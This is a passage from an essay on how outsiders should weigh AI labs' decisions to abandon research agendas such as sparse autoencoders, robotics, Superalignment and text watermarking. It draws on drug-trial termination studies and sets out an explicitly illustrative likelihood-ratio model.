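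One of Krieger's examples is epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO. Its developer, Incyte, announced in 2018 that the drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO inhibitor, citing the failure of a competitor's trial, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO inhibitor.

Most companies continued their projects even after a rival had the most relevant kind of failure. The average project had a 1.2% chance of ending in any quarter. Such a failure doubled that chance, but more than 97% of projects were still running at the end of the quarter.

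Krieger's paper does not show that the companies that stopped were right to do so. In some ways, they seem to have learned sensibly from rivals' failures. They reacted most to the failures most similar to their own projects, and companies with drugs in phase III, which had more data of their own, did not react to rivals' phase II failures. But Krieger points out that companies may also react more strongly to a failure in the same disease because it is more noticeable, even if it is no more informative.

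He estimates that learning from rivals led to about 129 extra terminations and redirected more than $2 billion in research spending. He also says that his estimates cannot show whether those terminations were wise. Judging that would require knowing how the dropped drugs would have performed, and nobody finished testing most of them.

### Dropped drugs that other companies took up

Drugs that change hands can be used to test whether the original owner knew something bad about them. If companies tend to sell drugs with hidden faults, the drugs they sell should fail more often than similar ones they keep. If they sell mainly for strategic reasons, the two groups should fail at about the same rate. A fair comparison would need drugs at the same stage of development and for similar diseases. It would also have to allow for differences in skill, since a small buyer might run a worse trial of a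 good drug.

*Drug repurposing* (Krishnamurthy, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 115 publications about why companies abandon promising drugs and how others revive them. It did not make this comparison, and many of the publications were news articles or opinion pieces. Its cases still show how hard it can be to separate strategic reasons for abandoning a drug from evidence about the drug itself.

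AstraZeneca, for example, sold Millendo Therapeutics the rights to a schizophrenia drug. The drug had not worked for schizophrenia, but its hormonal side effects suggested that it might treat polycystic ovary syndrome, which was not one of AstraZeneca's priorities. Millendo wanted the drug partly because of these side effects, so they were not a hidden fault. AstraZeneca's results were evidence against using the drug for schizophrenia, but they were also a reason to try it for polycystic ovary syndrome.

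Pagoclone seems more likely to have had a lasting problem. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer studied it for anxiety in 1994, and Pfizer later licensed it but dropped it for lack of strong evidence that it worked. Endo Pharmaceuticals then tried it for stuttering and stopped, reportedly because it did not fit the company's priorities and had little commercial potential. Those reasons seem unrelated to whether the drug worked, but a drug that worked very well for stuttering would probably have had better commercial prospects.

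The review gives two explanations, in different places, for why Pfizer dropped the anxiety drug imagabalin. The first is that the drug seemed unlikely to help patients more than existing treatments did. The second is that Pfizer had just bought Wyeth, and both companies already had successful drugs with similar effects. Both explanations could be true, but a researcher could record the first as an efficacy problem and the second as a strategic decision. Pfizer cut nearly 20% of its development projects after the merger, so any count of its reasons would depend heavily on how researchers classified cases like this one.

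A company can also change its mind about its own results. Biogen declared its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab ineffective after phase III trials, then revived it after finding a benefit among some of the patients who had received the highest doses. A subgroup benefit found after a trial has failed is weak evidence that a drug works. But the reversal shows that even a company with all the data may not have a settled view when it stops a project.

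Revived drugs cannot show how often companies abandon good drugs, because buyers choose the most promising ones to revive. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that even the success rate of repurposed drugs was disputed. Some reviews put it at about 30%, compared with 10% for new drugs, while others found no advantage. Many repurposed drugs had also already been approved for another disease, so they were never failures.

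Mistaken decisions to stop are much harder to discover than mistaken decisions to continue. A later trial or a regulator will probably find the problem with a bad drug that managers continue, but usually nobody tests a good drug again after they drop it. One cause of mistaken stops, which the review calls the "class effect", is that managers think less of a drug because a similar one has failed. Krieger measured the same behaviour, which can be either sensible learning or an overreaction.

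### What carries over to AI labs

The results on low enrolment are the most useful for judging AI labs. When a team says that it ran out of computing power or lost its best people, that may be true, but the agenda's poor prospects may have caused the loss. Managers give less computing power to work they doubt, and good researchers leave projects that are going badly. A cut that affects every team at once, as the pandemic affected trials, is much more likely to be unrelated to the agenda's prospects.

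Outsiders could also copy the method of checking stated reasons against independent evidence. For an interpretability agenda, that evidence might be how well its techniques had worked for university groups using openly released models. If the evidence was usually poor for agendas that labs dropped for "staffing reasons", that explanation would deserve less trust. But labs have dropped far fewer safety agendas than companies have stopped trials, so nobody could estimate the effect nearly as precisely.

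Krieger's findings suggest that several labs' exits may not be independent evidence. If one lab drops a method and two others follow within six months, they may have been reacting to the first. Their decisions add much more evidence if they had run their own experiments than if they had only read the announcement.

The likelihood ratio of 4.8 does not carry over to AI research agendas. Drug companies usually drop a drug after trials that test whether it works against measures of success they chose in advance. An AI lab may drop an agenda before anyone has agreed what would count as success. A drug is also a particular molecule, whereas researchers can keep changing an agenda's central method, so a failed drug is more like one failed version of an agenda than a failed agenda. Drug companies seem to make a similar distinction, since they reacted far more to the failure of a drug like their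 own for the same disease than to the failure of one that shared only their drug's target.

Even drug companies stop many projects without announcing it. Among the projects that Krieger could follow for long enough, companies had officially discontinued 37%, and the figure rose to 51% when he also counted projects with no further reported development. AI labs have no equivalent of the trial registries and much weaker duties to disclose what they stop, so outsiders probably miss a larger share of abandoned agendas.

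A registry of safety agendas could be useful even with short entries. Yerunkar and colleagues were able to classify the reasons for 87% of the terminated trials they studied from explanations of no more than 160 characters. For an AI agenda, the most valuable detail to add would be whether the team had run its decisive experiment before it stopped.

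## How outsiders can work out the discount

No registry records how often AI labs drop research agendas that work, so outsiders have to build a likelihood ratio from rough estimates. A simple version needs three:

- If the agenda fails, the lab finds evidence of this and stops because of it with probability 0.6.
- If the agenda works, the lab gets misleading evidence and stops because of it with probability 0.05.
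- Independently, the lab stops for a non-evidential reason with probability n, which is the same whether or not the agenda works.

All the values here are illustrative. The lab continues only if it has neither kind of reason to stop. For a failing agenda the chance of that is 0.4 × (1 − n), so the chance of stopping is 0.6 + 0.4n. For a working agenda the chance of stopping is 0.05 + 0.95n. Dividing one by the other gives:

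likelihood ratio = (0.6 + 0.4n) / (0.05 + 0.95n)

| n | Failing agendas dropped | Working agendas dropped | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a dropped agenda works, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 12 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 10% | 6.4 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 14.5% | 4.4 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 24% | 2.8 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 52.5% | 1.5 | 40% |

Most of the discount comes from the first few percentage points of the chance that a lab stops for reasons unrelated to whether the agenda works. A one-in-twenty chance of such a stop nearly halves the likelihood ratio, because it almost doubles the number of working agendas that the lab drops but hardly changes the number of failing ones it drops.

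Of the three inputs, n, the chance that a lab drops an agenda for non-evidential reasons, usually matters most. With n at 0.2, catching 90% of failing agendas instead of 60% would raise the ratio only from 2.8 to 3.8, and cutting the rate of misleading evidence from 5% to 1% would raise it only from 2.8 to 3.3. The ratio can never exceed 1/n, which is 5 here, because even a lab whose experiments were never wrong would still drop a fifth of its working agendas. The rate of misleading evidence matters more only when n is close to zero, which is unlikely at a frontier lab. If a lab has a 10% chance each year of cutting an agenda for non-evidential reasons, n is 19% after two years and 41% after five.

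The assumption that n is the same for failing and working agendas is doubtful, because a team with bad results may find it harder to keep its staff and computing power. If n were 0.3 for failing agendas and 0.2 for working ones, the ratio would rise slightly, to 3.0. If those figures were reversed, it would fall to 2.0. An outsider with time to research only one number should therefore find out how often the lab drops agendas that work.

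### Questions that change the inputs

The value of n should be specific to one lab at one time, so an outsider can improve on a general guess by asking about the particular case. An outsider can start by asking whether the work stopped and whether the results are public, since the answers may make the other questions unnecessary.

| Question | Answers that raise the ratio | Answers that lower it |
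|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the work stop? | Nobody at the lab runs the experiments any more | Only the team or its name has gone |
| 2. Are the results public? | No, although the team had run its main experiments | Yes, so outsiders can judge them directly |
| 3. What else did the lab cut at the same time? | Nothing, and similar projects kept their funding | Unrelated projects too |
| 4. What did the lab gain by stopping? | Very little | Computing power, customers or less legal risk |
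| 5. Does it still use the method? | No, even where the method should help | Yes, in its own work |
| 6. Did the researchers continue elsewhere? | No, though they were free to | Yes |
| 7. Has the lab returned to it? | No, even after the obstacle it named had gone | Yes |

Doubt about whether the work stopped lowers the ratio a good deal. Suppose that news of a team's closure appears in 90% of cases where the work stops and 30% of cases where it continues under another name. If n is 0.2, the ratio for the news is 1.6, compared with 2.8 for a confirmed stop.

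Outsiders can check what a lab publishes, but the share of its publications about safety can fall without any cut in safety research. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a language model to sort them by title, then estimated what share of each company's output concerned safety. Anthropic's share fell clearly over time, but a commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate website that Finke had missed. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product side might have become more vocal. If a lab publishes ten safety papers a year while its other papers go from ten to thirty, safety falls from half to a quarter of the total.

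Another commenter objected that labs publish little of their work on frontier models, so outsiders cannot tell from public paper counts how labs divide their effort. This is a serious problem for comparing whole companies, but counts are more useful for a single agenda if they follow the same authors everywhere they publish. If a team averages four papers a year, appearing at random times, it will go six months without a paper about 14% of the time even if nothing has changed, but a full year only about 2% of the time. A year without a paper is therefore good evidence that something has changed, though the team may only have stopped publishing.

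If the results are public, an outsider should judge them first, then give the decision to abandon the agenda only a small additional likelihood ratio, such as 1.1 or 1.2. If the lab has published nothing, its silence adds evidence only to the extent that it usually explains such decisions.

n depends on what else the lab cut and what it gained by stopping. If every long-term project lost its budget in the same month, n might be 0.8 for each of them, which gives a ratio of only 1.1. If the lab cut one agenda and kept five similar ones, n might be 0.05 and the ratio 6.4. The ratio can fall below 1 if the lab gains more by stopping an agenda that works than one that doesn't, such as work on a monitor that keeps delaying launches.

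The last three questions concern what happened after the lab dropped the agenda, so their answers can correct an early estimate. A lab that relies on a method in its own work has presumably found it useful. Releasing the method for others to use is weaker evidence. Researchers who continue the work elsewhere have usually seen the lab's private results, although their skills also give them a reason to stay with the subject. A lab that returns to an agenda probably never thought it hopeless, unless a new law or customer forced it to return. These answers often have a common cause, such as a new source of data, so an outsider should not multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent.

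### Rough ranges for four cases

The ranges below are judgements about how strongly each decision supports the claim that the agenda fails. They would be different for narrower claims.

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), someone who has already read the results should give the decision a factor of about 1.1 to 1.5. Someone who has read only the announcement, and treats it as a summary of the results, could use 2 to 4 for the results and the decision together. The first figure is low mainly because the evidence is public, but also because Smith and colleagues described the change as short-term and Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out SAEs being useful on tasks they had not tested. The range stays above 1 because the team cut work on SAEs while continuing other interpretability research, which suggests that it doubted the method. The large collection of SAEs that McDougall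 and colleagues released later hardly changes this, since they made it mainly for other researchers.

For robotics, a range of 1.5 to 3 was reasonable when OpenAI's closure of the team became public in 2021. OpenAI had much better uses for its staff, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba did not sound as if he had seen the idea fail. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes him as saying he believed "quite strongly in the approach", and VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reports that he found the decision hard. Zaremba had led the work and had a reputation to protect, but his explanation, a shortage of robot data, has held up fairly well.

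OpenAI's return to robotics lowers the range to about 1 to 1.5. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that a laboratory opened in February 2025 had about 100 people collecting data, with staff training a robotic arm to do household tasks. The company was paying for the data that Zaremba had said was missing. The sources also called the project exploratory and not central to OpenAI's mission, so the return shows only that the company thought robotics was worth a try. For the narrower claim that self-generated data would never have been enough, the range should stay near 1.5 to 3, because the new laboratory relies on people to supply the data.

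Superalignment deserves a ratio between about 1 and 1.4. Fortune (2024) reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for computing power, and that the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Two executives whom the sources linked to the refusals did not respond to the magazine. If the report is right, n was high. The shortage would also have lowered the chance that the team would find and act on a fatal flaw in its agenda, because it could not run its best experiments. If that chance was only 30%, the ratio with n at 0.5 is 1.2 instead of 1.5. The range also allows for the possibility that leaders refused the requests because they doubted the research, although Jan Leike's decision to continue the work at Anthropic is evidence in the research's favor.

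OpenAI's delay in releasing the ChatGPT watermark has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 to 1.3 for the claim that the method cannot identify unedited text. OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the detector whether or not it worked. Its later return to text watermarking adds little evidence, because EU law required it.

The tests that OpenAI published with its new watermark, textGrain, are much better evidence than the delay. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026), OpenAI set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake. At that setting, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, but in far fewer on mathematics, where word choice is more limited. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with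 synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%.

These figures support OpenAI's old complaint that people could easily remove a watermark. OpenAI repeated it more mildly in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), which mentions "significant limitations". The company ran the tests itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a tool meant to satisfy regulators. Desmarais notes in *AI Text Watermarking* that it is uncertain whether textGrain meets the EU's rules, because there is no clear legal standard for how well a watermark should work. The method does fairly well on unedited text of a few hundred words. Someone who in 2024 took the delay as proof that watermarking fails would have been wrong about unedited text but largely right about catching people who edit it.

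The SAE team explained itself in unusual detail. A commenter on Google DeepMind's December 2025 essay thanked Neel Nanda, who runs the team, and added, "Most people pivot quietly." An outsider judging a typical exit will have to leave several of the seven questions unanswered and use a wider range.

### Combining the decisions of several labs

If labs run their own experiments and decide separately, an outsider can multiply their ratios. With a ratio of 2.8 for each lab, two exits give about 7.8 and three give about 22. Starting from even odds, the chance that the agenda works falls to 26% after one exit, 11% after two and 4% after three.

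A lab that copies another adds no evidence, because it would have stopped whether or not the agenda works. Its own ratio is 1, so the combined ratio stays at 2.8. Real labs may sometimes copy and sometimes decide for themselves. If the second lab is equally likely to do either, its exit has a probability of 84% when the agenda fails and 62% when it works, a ratio of about 1.35.

Labs can also stop together because of a shared cause, such as a recession or a new law. Suppose that n is again 0.2 but now stands for an event that makes both labs stop at once. Otherwise each lab goes by its own evidence. Both labs then stop in 48.8% of cases if the agenda fails and 20.2% if it works:

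| How the second lab came to stop | Combined ratio | Chance that the agenda works, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| It decided independently | 7.8 | 11% |
| It copied with a probability of one half | 3.8 | 21% |
| It always copies | 2.8 | 26% |
| Both labs were exposed to the same non-evidential event | 2.4 | 29% |

In the bottom row, two exits are weaker evidence than one, because two labs stopping at once makes it more likely that the shared event occurred, and so less likely that either lab had found a flaw.

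The same caution applies when labs take up an agenda together. In August 2026, two months before OpenAI announced its EU watermark, Anthropic began marking Claude's text. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026) explains that Anthropic did so after signing a code of practice for the same EU law, so the two decisions are not independent evidence in favor of watermarking. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark by region, so the wider scope is not a sign of greater confidence in the method.

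When one lab stops and another continues, the decision to continue is also evidence. With n at 0.2, labs continue 32% of failing agendas and 76% of working ones, so continuing has a failing-to-working ratio of 0.42. Multiplying that by the 2.8 for stopping gives about 1.2, so an outsider who started at even odds should end at a 46% chance that the agenda works. The two decisions nearly cancel, provided that the second lab is testing the agenda seriously. Continuing is stronger evidence if the lab has excellent alternatives, and adds almost nothing if the lab is just keeping one person on the project out of habit.

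An outsider should first check that the labs really disagree. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) set DeepMind's retreat from SAEs beside Dario Amodei's essay from the following month. But Amodei's hope for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years concerned the whole field, so it should not cancel the DeepMind team's doubts about one method. If two labs do disagree about the same method, their published experiments are better evidence than either lab's decision, and an outsider might pay to repeat the experiment they disagree about.

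### The numbers are invented

Anyone who reacts to a lab's exit is already guessing how often labs drop good work, and writing the guess down lets other people dispute it. The formula's inputs are still guesses, which the drug figures cannot replace, and a critic could fairly say that the formula makes them look more reliable than they are.

The ratio cannot exceed 1/n however good the lab's experiments are, and copied decisions add nothing whatever the first lab's ratio. Within those limits, an outsider can try a wide range of inputs. Suppose the chance of stopping on evidence is between 0.4 and 0.8 for a failing agenda and between 0.02 and 0.15 for a working one, and n is between 0.1 and 0.5. The ratio then runs from about 1.2 to 7, so someone who began at even odds should end up giving the agenda a 13% to 45% chance of working. That range is too wide to settle much, but it is inconsistent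 with treating a lab's exit as proof that the idea is dead. If 13% and 45% would lead to different decisions, the outsider needs better evidence about the case rather than a more elaborate formula.

### Deferring to the lab

Outsiders may also want to skip the calculation and trust the labs, because frontier labs have better access to their models than anyone else, and an outsider who doesn't know the subject will rarely do better than a lab's considered opinion. If a lab's researchers say plainly that an agenda fails, explain why and gain nothing by saying so, most outsiders should largely accept it.

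But a decision to stop is often a poor guide to what the researchers believe. An outsider who deferred to Zaremba in 2021 would have kept a good deal of faith in his team's approach to robot learning. Smith and colleagues wrote that future SAE work was valuable and suggested projects for others, such as finding what limits SAEs on practical tasks or training acceptable ones with much less compute. A funder who trusted them completely would have moved some money out of SAEs and into those projects, whereas one who copied their decision would have stopped paying for basic SAE research.

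Researchers inside labs can also be slow to see a problem. The commenter who noted that most people pivot quietly said he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had therefore left it out of a list of open safety problems. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". One critic who feels vindicated is weak evidence, because others have no doubt been equally confident and wrong. But DeepMind's team had excellent access to models and, by its own account, was still slow to learn much about SAEs.

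### Belief and action

An outsider who lowers her estimate of a research agenda after a lab abandons it should still decide what to do based on the resources she would need and her alternatives. Google DeepMind's team made the same point when it told other researchers that they could better judge where their own advantage lay.

Some readers of that essay thought even this way of choosing projects was too cautious. One commenter argued that reasoning about comparative advantage, or about what will pay off within ten years, steers people away from scientific breakthroughs, because nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest improvements. Both could be right about different researchers, since a university can take on more long shots than a lab that expects very capable AI soon.

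Suppose a doctoral student and a foundation both gave an agenda a 40% chance of working before a lab dropped it. The odds of failure were 1.5 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 2.8 raises them to 4.2 to 1, so both should now give the agenda a 19% chance. The foundation could spend the same money on another agenda with a 30% chance of an equally valuable result, so it should switch. The student has already written her code and has two years of funding, and starting again would be slow. Her threshold for continuing is 10%, as in the earlier calculation for labs, so she should carry on.

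If another lab then ran its own experiments and also stopped, her estimate would fall to about 8%, and she should look for a new topic. If that lab had stopped only because the first one did, her estimate would still be 19%, and she should keep going.
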